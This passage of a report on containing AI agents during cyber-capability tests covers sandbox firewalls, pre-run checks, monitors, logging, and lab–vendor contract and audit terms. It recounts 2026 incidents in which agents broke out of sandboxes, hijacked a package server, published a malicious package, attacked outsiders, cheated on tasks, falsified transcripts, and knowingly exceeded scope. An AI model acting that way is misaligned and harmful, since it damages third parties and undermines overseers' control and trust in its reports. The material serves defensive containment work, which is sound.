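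Stricter rules could also give labs an excuse to deny outsiders access. Hurel and colleagues find that security concerns already lead developers to restrict access, and cite a warning that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". In Europe, if fewer evaluators qualified, more labs could claim the exemption for labs that can't find a qualified evaluator, and their models would go without independent tests.

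Rules that cover only evaluators would also miss failures in a lab's own environment, like OpenAI's, and could push labs to move their hacking tests in-house.

These objections are strong against a broad licensing system but much weaker against a narrow duty on whoever runs a dangerous test. That duty could require pre-run validation, which even a small research group could manage, and prompt notice to the lab and any outsider the model attacks. Applying the same duty to labs would remove the incentive to move tests in-house.

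The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose could make such a duty easier to accept. They would legally protect people who test or audit AI in good faith, if auditors follow established best practices. An evaluator that had checked its network and kept a record would have some protection if a model then escaped through an unknown software flaw, unlike one that had skipped the check.

California's planned review of its law is unlikely to change what counts as an incident. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the act's definitions by January 1, 2027, but only those that determine which models and developers the act covers. New York could do more, because its new office can consider additional reporting requirements. It could ask labs to report any attack on an outsider during a test, including a test at a vendor, even if the damage is less than $1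 billion. Labs would then have a strong reason to demand the same information from their vendors.

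## Technical controls a lab can require and check

A lab can require its vendors to contain AI agents even if no law does. Between late August and November 2026, Anthropic, AISI and government agencies in the United States and Australia published measures for such tests, and their advice overlaps heavily. Most of the measures are cheap, and a lab can check nearly all of them without relying on the vendor's word. The most important is a network block that the agent can't change, which would have stopped every known attack from Irregular's machines.

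### What Anthropic and AISI changed

On August 31, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices covering isolation, pre-test checks, the wording of prompts and live monitoring. The practices apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber tests with its own sandboxes, control programs or agents, and Anthropic says it follows them too. Anthropic had already resumed outside testing when it published them.

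AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident and promised to make three changes before restarting them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes as tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs its tests and their environments. On October 1, AISI said it had made all three with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency. It could then resume most of its testing, though it says work remains.

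Anthropic and AISI differ most on internet access. Anthropic allows none by default and works out exceptions with the evaluator. AISI committed to tighter controls on access, which leaves more room for tests with internet access. AISI's third change is also broader than the matching item on Anthropic's list. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution, while AISI reconsidered the tests themselves, which makes sense because errors in its prompts contributed to its incident. A lab that uses several evaluators should ask each one which rule applies to the test it is ordering.

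Neither set of rules binds the industry. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements, although it hopes that shared practice could later inform formal standards. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices, which are also voluntary. It comes from the US agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and infrastructure security (CISA), which use "super intelligence" for the most capable AI systems. They define a "near-miss" as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. An open connection that no model used would plausibly qualify, so a lab that adopts the definition can count faults as well as attacks.

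Irregular promised in August to publish a white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access. As of early December it does not appear to have done so, which leaves outsiders with only the short list of lessons in its August report.

### A block the agent cannot change

A sandbox's firewall should run outside the machine the agent uses. Otherwise, an agent that gains administrator rights on that machine can switch the firewall off, and hacking tests often involve gaining such rights. The cloud provider's network rules or a separate gateway can serve as the firewall. Either should block all connections by default and allow only the few the test needs. Under Anthropic's practices, the only permitted outside connection is to the model's own API, through which programs send it prompts and receive replies.

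In July, an outer block of this kind stopped an OpenAI agent that had broken out of its sandbox, but the agent then got out through the package server. This exposed a weakness in lists of approved destinations. An agent that takes over an approved service gains whatever connections that service has, as GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains. GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, recommends limiting the package server's own connections to the registries it serves, refusing administrative requests from machines that only need to download packages, and treating any service that an untrusted agent can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

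Limiting the server's connections would have reduced OpenAI's problem the most, but it isn't enough on its own. Claude Mythos 5 did its damage on PyPI, a registry that a package server might well be allowed to contact. The server should therefore be able to download from registries but not upload to them. A server with a fixed set of packages and no internet connection is safer still, and is enough for many tests.

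The NIST, NSA and CISA practices also call for a strict list of allowed destinations, with any necessary access going through a monitored gateway. They add single-use machines and limits on communication between agents, which matter when many agents run at once. Such limits would have removed the message board on which OpenAI's agents shared methods and stolen logins. Single-use machines would have helped AISI less, because its agents left accounts for one another on GitHub, and rebuilding AISI's own machines would not have deleted those accounts.

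A default block on outbound connections would have stopped the attacks from Irregular's machines and kept Kimi K3 from downloading its answers from GitHub. To check that the block is in place, a lab can ask for read-only access to the live firewall rules and for the names of the people who can change them. A network diagram isn't enough because it shows only what the engineers intended.

### Keys to the model

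A program that uses a model through an API presents a key, a secret string that identifies the account. In a test with reduced safeguards, that key may give access to a version of the model that will help with hacking. If the key is stored in the sandbox, an agent or an intruder who got in could copy it and run the model elsewhere without monitoring. The US agencies tell operators to pay particular attention to channels for unmonitored use of a model.

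Anthropic's practices keep the keys outside the test environment. The control program can hold the key, or a relay can add it to each request after the request leaves the sandbox. The lab can search a sample sandbox for keys before a run. Because the lab issues the keys, it can also see which addresses use them and cancel any that appear where they shouldn't. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. If a key expires at the end of a run, anyone who finds it later can't use it.

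No known escape in 2026 depended on a stolen model key, so this control would not have stopped any of them. The closest case involved OpenAI's containers, which shared one login to a package server. If each run had used its own download-only login, agents would have had to exploit a flaw before they could leave files on the server for one another.

### Testing the sandbox from inside

Even a well-placed firewall can have a wrong rule. Pre-run validation checks for this by running a small program inside the sandbox, with the agent's permissions, that tries to reach the internet. The program should try both domain names and numeric addresses, and more than one type of connection, because a rule may block web traffic but allow other kinds. It should also try a connection that ought to work, such as the one to the simulated target, because a broken program that can't connect to anything would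 make the sandbox appear closed. If any forbidden attempt succeeds, the run should not start.

It is important to test the connection instead of comparing the settings with a template, because the template may contain the same mistake.

The lab can gather some of this evidence itself by setting up a server on the internet and having the vendor's program try to contact the server before each run. Any request that arrives proves that the sandbox is open, and the lab learns this as soon as the vendor does. If no request arrives, the sandbox may be closed or the program may not have run, so the lab also needs the vendor's record of the attempt.

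Anthropic wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. But an evaluation can consist of thousands of runs, and Irregular says its experiments often use different parameters. Any of those differences could affect the network, so the program should run on every new machine and again after every change. This takes a few seconds, whereas the runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations took 10 hours or more.

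Anthropic also asks for a more demanding test before the real work starts. The model analyses the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Because the model is being told to attempt exactly what the lab fears, people supervise the test closely, there is no internet access, and ideally the whole test takes place inside a second sandbox. The US agencies similarly recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, but using AI only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

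A supervised escape attempt is probably the best way to find unknown flaws before a run. OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed a simple connection check because they had no direct route to the internet. But GitLab says that OpenAI and Hugging Face put the agents' takeover of the package server within roughly the first half hour of the test. A supervised attempt lasting a few hours, with a copy of the server, might have exposed the remaining flaws before OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7. The attempt could also have failed, which would have been weak evidence of security.

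Checks for configuration mistakes will not catch access that was granted deliberately but unwisely. On July 7, AISI published an account of its engineers using leading models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Eighteen days later, AISI's agents began acting against outsiders through a connection that AISI had opened on purpose.

### Names and addresses that lead nowhere

Using reserved domain names is a simple way to prevent a scenario's fictional company from sharing an address with a real one. In 1999, the Internet Engineering Task Force reserved several domain endings, including .test and .example, so that nobody could register a site under them. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, set aside .internal for private networks in 2024. Some blocks of numeric addresses are also reserved and don't lead anywhere on the public internet. A scenario that uses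 the reserved names works normally inside the sandbox, because the vendor's own name server answers the requests. If the network is open by mistake, a request for the fictional company's site still doesn't reach anyone else's site.

A short program can list every domain and address in a scenario's files and flag any outside the reserved sets. The lab can run it on files from the vendor, or write the program and ask the vendor to run it.

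Irregular instead plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, because people keep registering new domains. This is better than checking only once, when the scenario is new, but it depends on a complete search, and Irregular's first search missed a little-known domain. Rechecking would also miss near matches. In one run that Irregular describes, a model moved on to a site with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials. Reserved domain endings don't fully solve this either, since a model may search for the company by name or try a more common ending. The invented name should therefore be odd enough that a web search finds nothing like it.

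Reserved domains would probably have prevented the attacks on the company whose name Irregular had accidentally used. They would not have stopped the malicious package, because PyPI package names are separate from domain names. The vendor could have stopped the package by registering its invented name with a harmless placeholder, so that the model could not publish under it.

One objection is that a company with a web address ending in .test looks fake, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently. In an experiment AISI described in April, an open-source agent called OpenClaw, running in a sandbox on the institute's research platform, worked out that it was being evaluated. AISI warns that this kind of awareness threatens the validity of experiments. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent also identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators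 was.

But OpenClaw reached that conclusion from the nature of its deployment and its knowledge of AISI's work, so realistic domain names would not have prevented it. In the tests at Irregular, the prompts openly described the environment as a simulation, so a .test address would have given the models no new information. The objection is stronger when a lab wants to know how a model behaves when it believes it is doing ordinary work. For those tests, the vendor can use .internal, which a real company might also use, or buy ordinary-looking domains, which cost little, and keep them so that nobody else can own them.

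### A task with a solution

Agents look for other routes when the permitted one is closed, as several did in the tests at Irregular. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm before a run that each challenge is "actually solvable in principle".

The best evidence that a challenge can be solved is a reference solution, a script that solves it in the same environment the agent will use. The lab can ask for the script's output from the day of the run, because the machines may have changed since an earlier test. If a complete script is too difficult to write, the vendor can at least confirm that each machine responds and that the flag is in place.

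A challenge that is solvable at the start can become impossible during the run, as happened with Anthropic's internal research model when its target shut down. The vendor should therefore keep checking the target and end the run if it disappears. Agents also need a working command for giving up, which made a large difference in Anthropic's reruns.

This control might have prevented some of the trouble at other organisations. AISI's agents believed their task had no legitimate solution, and the first OpenAI agent to misuse the package server couldn't open the files it needed. But agents also cheat on tasks they can solve. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could already produce the flags. Making tasks solvable reduces the risk by removing one reason for agents to leave the sandbox, but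 it doesn't contain them.

### Scope written as an instruction

Anthropic asks for every prompt to state the permitted targets and actions and the network boundary. It wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and the model may conclude that whatever it finds must be part of the simulation.

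The lab often writes the prompt, so it should send the final text to the vendor, and someone at each company should compare it with the actual network, which takes one careful reading. At Irregular, that comparison could have revealed that the machines had internet access even though the prompt said they didn't.

The prompt is a fairly weak restraint on the model. AISI's prompt named systems in and out of scope, but it did not explicitly tell agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, according to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service. A clearer prompt might have helped, but GitLab reports that one agent at OpenAI noted that external exploitation was outside its instructions and continued anyway. In Anthropic's reruns, reminders about scope also lost much of their effect within a few turns.

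A written scope is still useful to people and monitors. Without one, a reviewer who sees a model attack a website may not know whether the vendor built that website for the test.

### Monitors that end the run

Anthropic wants evaluators to continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules, and it must be given the scope of the exercise. If a run leaves that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. In its own tests, Anthropic also uses a classifier that blocks suspicious commands before they execute.

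Stopping a run automatically matters as much as detecting a problem. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June 27 alert. The US agencies recommend deciding in advance how to respond to defined scenarios and building systems that enforce those responses automatically, so the decision doesn't fall to a tired employee who is reluctant to ruin an expensive run. The system should also stop the run if the monitor crashes.

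Irregular objects that existing monitors can't handle hacking tests because they flag most of what a model is supposed to do. This is a real problem. Suppose a monitor catches every attack on an outsider and wrongly flags only 1 percent of ordinary runs. Over the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, it would raise about 1,410 false alarms and six real ones, so a person would have to read about 235 ordinary transcripts for each one that contained an attack. By Irregular's account, current tools wrongly flag far more than 1 percent.

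The objection applies to monitors that judge whether an action looks like an attack, but not to a monitor that checks only where a connection is going. In a test that should be closed, any connection to an outside address is a fault, however the model explains it, and the permitted attacks on simulated machines don't set off the alarm. This rule would have ended the runs at Irregular at the first contact with the internet. False alarms also do less harm when the response is automatic, because losing and repeating 1 percent of runs is a small burden compared with reading 1,410 transcripts.

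Rules about which network destinations an agent may contact may become more valuable as models change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitors that judge an agent's behavior usually read its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, but a network rule doesn't need that text. Tests with permitted internet access need both kinds of check, because a connection to GitHub may be a harmless download or the start of an attack.

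A lab can test the alarm by asking the vendor to run a harmless script that contacts one of the lab's servers, then timing how long the run lasts before it is stopped. The Australian Signals Directorate advises testing emergency shutdown procedures before they are needed. AISI, whose agents were active for three days, would have benefited most from such an alarm.

### Full logs, and why samples miss so much

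A lab needs logs to discover an escape after it happens. A useful log contains the full transcript, the exact prompt, the firewall rules in force, and every outside connection the network allowed or blocked. The vendor should store the log where the agent can't alter it, because at least one of Irregular's scenarios required the model to try to avoid detection.

The lab can check for gaps in the vendor's transcripts by comparing them with its own records. It knows how many requests its model received through the vendor's key, and each request should appear in a transcript. Without a full inventory of transcripts, a review can miss whole sets of them, as Anthropic's first review did.

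Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after a test. The July figures show how little a sample can find. Six of the 141,006 runs contained attacks. If a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of the runs and recognises every attack, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − *f*)⁶

A reviewer who reads 1 percent of the runs, or about 1,410 transcripts, has a 6 percent chance of finding at least one attack. Reading 10 percent, or about 14,100 transcripts, raises the chance to 47 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the reviewer would have to read about 39 percent, or roughly 55,000 transcripts. If the reviewer recognised only half of the attacks, the chance with a 10 percent sample would fall to 26 percent.

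A sample that catches one attack can also miss the others. Four of the six runs came from the exercise with the mistaken company name, and the other two incidents involved one run each, so a 10 percent sample would catch all three incidents only about once in 290 attempts. Labs should scan every transcript automatically and have people review the ones the scan flags. Anthropic later did this with 481 million transcripts, so a large number of transcripts is not a good reason to skip it. Anthropic has also encouraged other labs to review their old records.

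The overall attack rate, about one in 23,500 runs, also understates the danger in a misconfigured scenario, because the average may include many runs in which the model had no opportunity or no reason to leave.

Suppose a vendor ran such a scenario 500 times and four of the runs contained attacks. That would be a rate of 0.8 percent, about 190 times the overall rate. If the lab then ordered another 500 runs and relied on the overall rate, it would estimate the chance of at least one attack at about 2 percent, when the real chance would be about 98 percent. The 500 runs are invented, but the rate can be high in a single scenario with an open network. In AISI's incident, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

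Checking for an open connection takes far less work than looking for attacks. A vendor with 200 scenarios could run one short check on each, while someone would have to read 55,000 transcripts for a good chance of finding a single attack. If settings vary between runs, the vendor needs to check every run.

### Tests that need the internet

Irregular and AISI both see internet access as a way to make some tests more realistic. This realism matters because if a closed test underestimates what a model can do for criminals, the lab may release the model with too few safeguards, which could harm many more people than a testing accident.

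Irregular gives no figures for how much a closed test underestimates a model. A vendor can copy much of what an attacker gets from the internet into the sandbox, including manuals, descriptions of known flaws and common hacking tools. Live services such as email and code-hosting sites are harder to imitate convincingly. A lab could measure the gap by giving a model the same tasks in a closed environment with good offline copies and in a small set of closely supervised runs with limited internet access. If the scores barely differ, the lab doesn't need to open the network for the thousands of other runs.

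Some tests will still need a live connection. For these, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope. That is the right condition, because containment then depends on monitoring instead of a closed network. The connection should pass through a gateway that permits access only to listed sites and, where possible, only reading from them. OpenAI's agents wrote to Hugging Face through a gateway intended for browsing, so a gateway that only forwards requests offers little protection.

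Open tests should also be few enough for a person to watch every run. That is possible with ten runs, but not with several thousand in the two or three days that Irregular usually has. Even ten runs would have a better than even chance of at least one unsanctioned action, at AISI's rate of about one run in 12.

Permission to use the internet should expire when the model changes. Otherwise, people may rely on a judgment about earlier models, as AISI did. A newer model isn't necessarily safer. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach victims through the software they rely on) in simulations more often than the company's previous models did.

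Irregular's argument therefore supports allowing access in a small number of supervised exceptions, but not leaving it on across a large set of routine tests.

The table estimates what each control would have done in four of the 2026 incidents if the operator had applied it properly.

| Control | Mistaken company name at Irregular | Malicious package at Irregular | OpenAI and Hugging Face | UK AI Security Institute |
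|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound access blocked outside the sandbox | Stopped it | Stopped it | Stopped it only if the block also covered the package server | Stopped it, but removed access that the test's designers wanted |
| Model keys held outside | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Connection check before each run | Stopped it | Stopped it | Missed the flaws; a supervised escape attempt might have found them | No effect, since the network was open on purpose |
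| Reserved names and addresses | Probably stopped it | No effect unless the vendor also registered the package name | No effect | No effect |
| Check that the task is solvable | Made it less likely | Unclear | Might have prevented some early misuse of the server, but not the July attack | Made it less likely |
| Scope stated as instructions | Might have helped | Might have helped | Little effect; one agent knowingly exceeded its scope | Might have helped |
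| Live monitoring with automatic stop | Ended the run at first outside contact | Ended the run before the model published the package | Could have ended the runs in May | Could have ended the runs on the first day |
| Full logs with complete review | Found it afterward | Found it afterward | Could have revealed the pattern in May | Found the full extent afterward |

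## Contract terms and audit rights

A contract between a lab and its vendor can name the party responsible for each setting, including who checks the firewall rules, and specify who pays for a mistake, such as one that lets an agent break into someone else's website. It can also entitle the lab to evidence that the vendor could otherwise refuse to hand over, such as the live firewall rules and the record of each pre-run check.

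A contract has no effect on an agent, and an engineer in a hurry may never have read it. The contract helps only if a specific person has to do each check and someone at the other company will ask for the result.

### A model from bank regulation

European banks already have to write contracts of this kind. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed how financial firms manage risks from their technology suppliers. Articles 28 to 30 cover what a firm must do before signing, what the contract must contain and how the firm checks on the supplier afterward.

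Under Article 28, a bank stays fully responsible for its legal obligations when it uses outside technology suppliers. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, decide in advance how often to audit and what to examine, and make sure its auditors have the skills to assess technically complex services. It must be able to end a contract if it finds evidence of weaknesses in a supplier's risk management. Under Article 29, before signing a contract for an important service, the bank must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and what risks a chain of subcontractors would add.

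Article 30 requires every contract to describe the service, state whether the supplier may subcontract important parts of it, and oblige the supplier to help with incidents, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. For critical or important functions, the supplier must also report anything that could materially affect its service, and give the bank or its chosen auditor unrestricted rights of access and inspection. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance.

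Most of these provisions suit a lab and its evaluation vendor. Under a rule like Article 28's, Meta could still have named Irregular as the cause of the open connection, but that would not have reduced Meta's responsibility. The clause on other clients would be useful at a firm like Irregular, where one lab's inspectors might otherwise see a rival's unreleased model running.

A lab copying DORA's clauses would need to change some of them. The stricter clauses apply when a supplier's failure would seriously harm the bank. A hacking test can harm a stranger without harming the lab, so a lab needs a different trigger, such as any test in which a model with reduced safeguards can run code. DORA is also meant to keep services running, so Article 30 requires a transition period when a bank leaves an important supplier, whereas the safe response to a problem in a hacking test is to stop. The three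 articles don't cover compensation for strangers or warnings to a supplier's other clients, so a lab would have to add both. A bank that neglects its contracts answers to a financial regulator, but no regulator would check on a lab that had copied the clauses voluntarily.

### Terms on what a test can reach

The contract should require both companies to sign a one-page isolation specification for each scenario, listing every outside destination the test machines may contact. For most hacking tests, the only entry would be the model's API. The draft term reads, "If a test machine can reach anything that is not on the list, the vendor does not start the run." Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about the open connection, and signing such a page would have forced them to compare assumptions. The specification would also supply the written commitment that a SOC 2 audit needs.

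A table then lists who sets each item and who verifies it. The same company should never do both, because people tend to overlook their own mistakes.

| Item | Who sets it | Who verifies it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound firewall rules | Vendor | Lab | Read-only view of the live rules, and the pre-run connection check |
| What the prompt tells the model about the network | Lab | Vendor | Final prompt compared with the specification |
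| Fictional company and package names | Vendor | Lab | Automated search of the scenario's files |
| Model version and safeguards removed | Lab | Vendor | Written confirmation before the run |
| A solution to each task | Vendor | Lab | Output of a reference solution from the day of the run |
| A working command for giving up | Whoever supplies the control program | The other company | A trial run that uses the command |
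| Automatic stop | Vendor | Lab | An unannounced drill |

The row on solutions needs some flexibility. OpenAI reports that before the Hugging Face incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and that 93 percent of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The test's developers had not made tasks impossible on purpose, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable, as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains. A contract that demanded a solution for every task would tempt a vendor to give false assurances. It is better to let the vendor mark a task as having no known solution, and to run such tasks with a shorter time limit and closer supervision.

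A specification goes out of date, so *each company should tell the other before changing anything the specification depends on*. The vendor should give notice before copying an old scenario or moving to another cloud, and the lab should give notice when it sends a more capable model. AISI kept using a decision about internet access that it had made for earlier models, and such a notice would at least have prompted someone to reconsider it.

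The term on sub-suppliers might read: *the vendor names every company whose machines or software stand between the agent and the internet, and gets the lab's consent before adding another*. The term would apply, for example, if a vendor moved its sandboxes from a product that blocks outgoing traffic by default to one that allows it. OpenAI's agents escaped through software from JFrog, so the list has to include tools as well as cloud providers. A small vendor can't make a large cloud company accept special terms, but it can take responsibility for every setting the cloud company lets customers control and let the lab see those settings.

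### Terms on evidence and warnings

Anthropic found the January intrusion in August. If the transcripts had been deleted after 90 days, the evidence would have disappeared in the spring. A reasonable contract term would require the vendor to keep transcripts, prompts, firewall rules and network logs for at least a year after the test, and to give the lab a copy on request.

The network logs matter because transcripts are not always accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, making it appear that one command had run when another had. All the falsifications they saw were small, but a lab that relied only on transcripts could miss a larger one.

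The lab and the vendor also need to agree beforehand on how they will share evidence. Irregular writes that sharing transcripts after an incident requires "a carefully tailored framework set up ahead of time". The framework could specify which details the vendor removes to protect other clients, who at the lab may read the rest, and how quickly the vendor must deliver it.

A vendor can keep records without anyone reading them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm may hold the evidence, and may not review it unless someone outside asks. If nobody reads the records, a reporting deadline that starts only when somebody notices an incident may never start. The contract therefore needs two linked duties: *the vendor scans every transcript within seven days of the end of a test, and tells the lab within 24 hours if it suspects that a model has contacted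 anything outside the specification*. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its incident, so it would have missed the 24-hour deadline.

The lab and the vendor should also decide in advance which of them will notify outsiders affected by an incident. Lowenstein Sandler advises businesses to ask whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment. This helps a lab's customers, but the owner of an unrelated website has no agreement with anyone involved, so the duty to notify that owner has to come from the contract between the lab and the vendor. The lab is usually the better choice to send the warning, since people are more likely to respond to a well-known company.

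The contract could word the right to halt tests as *either company can stop a run at once, and the run restarts only when a named person at each company has approved it*. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A lab could hold its vendors to the same limit. The vendor should still receive its fee when it stops a run in good faith, because otherwise it would lose money by being cautious.

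The last term in this group is permission to warn. *The vendor may immediately tell its other clients that a shared environment has a fault, what the fault is and which dates it covers, without saying whose model was involved.* In July, Irregular told OpenAI about the open connection two days after hearing of it from Anthropic. That was quick, but labs expect evaluators to sign confidentiality agreements, and a cautious lawyer could read one as forbidding such a warning. It isn't publicly known whether Irregular had to ask Anthropic for permission first.

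### Who pays the people outside the contract

A lab and a vendor can use their contract to settle which of them ultimately bears an outsider's loss, and to promise the outsider payment without a lawsuit. The contract can't take away the outsider's right to sue either company. The clause might read: *the lab pays an outsider's reasonable costs of investigation and repair, whoever was at fault, and then recovers from the vendor the share that the table of duties assigns to it*. The lab should pay first because it has far more money and the outsider may never have heard of the vendor. The contract has to state that outsiders can enforce this promise, since in many legal systems only the parties to a contract can normally enforce it.

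Damages could exceed what a small firm can afford. Fifteen systems ran the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published. If each owner had spent $200,000 on repairs, the total would have been $3 million. With its liability capped at $500,000, a vendor would pay a sixth of the total and the lab would pay the rest. Vendors commonly insist on such caps, and a firm of 50 people could hardly sign without one. The cap also gives the lab a financial reason to inspect. But a vendor that risks little may become careless, so the cap shouldn't protect a vendor that skipped the pre-run check.

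Insurance can cover part of the gap. The contract should set a minimum amount of coverage and require written confirmation from the insurer that the policy covers damage an AI agent does outside its test. Otherwise the insurer could refuse a claim on the grounds that the vendor had instructed the model to hack something. If the evaluator is small, the lab can pay its premium.

In its July report, Anthropic wrote that it was working with two of the affected organisations on repairs. Who paid for the repairs does not appear to be public.

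### What is known of labs' actual contracts

Anthropic and Irregular have not published the contract for their tests. Outsiders therefore don't know whether it specified the network, whether Anthropic could inspect the machines, how long Irregular had to keep logs or who was liable for harm to others. The same is true of Irregular's contracts with OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic's admission of a misunderstanding suggests that its agreement either didn't cover internet access or covered it in a document the people running the tests didn't use.

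Slightly more is known about the period since August, when Anthropic asked its testing partners to commit to its safety practices. In September, Anthropic described these as requirements that partners "must meet" before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, but it does not say whether the practices are now part of its contracts or what happens to a partner that breaks one. Irregular also plans to document each test's setup with its customers, which may or may not have led to new contract terms.

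Labs have been much more open about their agreements with outsiders who assess the labs themselves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors and sets out protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. One of them, Apollo Research, obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A similar right would let an evaluation vendor publish its isolation terms without revealing anything about a client's model. Labs have little reason to refuse, because nothing about a closed network is commercially sensitive.

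### Five ways to check a vendor

A contract can give a lab the right to several kinds of audit, which differ mainly in how much they rely on the vendor's beliefs about its own systems.

| Kind of audit | What the lab sees | Time needed | Would it have found Irregular's open connection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor's answers | Hours | No, if the vendor believed the network was closed |
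| Certificate review | An auditor's opinion on general controls | Hours | Very unlikely |
| Lab's own inspection | Live settings and a connection check | Days | Yes, if it covered an affected scenario |
| Surprise test | How the vendor works on an ordinary day | Minutes per test | Yes, if it covered an affected scenario |
| Independent investigation | Records and staff, within the agreed scope | Weeks or months | Yes, but normally only after an incident |

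A questionnaire is still useful before signing a contract because it shows whether a vendor has thought about outgoing traffic at all. The lab's own inspection is the first kind of audit that could show that an honest vendor is mistaken. But the vendor knows the inspectors are coming and will probably prepare its best scenarios with unusual care.

In a surprise test, the lab adds its own connection check to an ordinary run without warning. One senior person at the vendor knows the tests take place, but the engineers don't know when. The contract has to permit the tests, since the vendor might otherwise treat the check as an attack. If one run in 20 starts with a faulty network block, ten tests have about a 40 percent chance of catching at least one fault, and 45 tests have about a 90 percent chance. Surprise tests are also the best way to find out whether staff skip steps when they are short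 of time, which a scheduled visit would rarely reveal.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. This is a serious problem for audits of a model's behaviour but much less of one for containment, because the claim that a machine can't contact the internet is specific and anyone with access to the machine can test it in seconds.

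### METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Independent investigation is the most thorough kind of audit, and METR's work after the Hugging Face incident is the best public example. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee contracted to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they examined, June 26 to July 13. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

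OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. It limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. In return, they could describe the scope and terms of their work. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Wijk and colleagues worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that some agents had sacrificed their own runs to learn how the scorer worked. They attribute most of the activity to an unreleased research model. There was too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

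OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the team back after the team's draft reports raised questions about how the data had been compiled and what was missing. The third visit produced a more complete set of transcripts. A contract should allow for return visits, because an investigator who sees a vendor's records only once may never learn what the first selection left out.

For a lab that wants to know why containment failed, the limits on scope matter more than the redactions. According to Greenblatt (2026), who summarises the work under the same title, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The investigation was therefore a good independent study of how the agents behaved, but not an audit of OpenAI's network. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was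 published and did not check its claims.

METR's investigation of the incidents at Irregular has broader terms. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, which it and METR can extend. METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. If the work began when Anthropic announced the agreement in September, the initial eight weeks ended in November. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published any findings.

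METR has published other work on Anthropic since then. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues covers part of a risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely in that assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would have a weaker case for similar redactions in the report on the incidents, because knowing when someone left a network open would not help a competitor build a better model.

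Even a full report may leave the vendor's side of the incident unclear. In describing the agreement, Anthropic promises access to its own records and staff but does not mention Irregular's. A lab can fix this for future incidents by requiring in each vendor's contract that an independent investigator get the same access to the vendor as to the lab.

METR wants to go further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It recommends that companies track such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That access would help answer questions about a model's behaviour, but to explain an open connection, an investigator mostly needs the firewall's history and a short interview with whoever configured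 it.

### Power, cost and time

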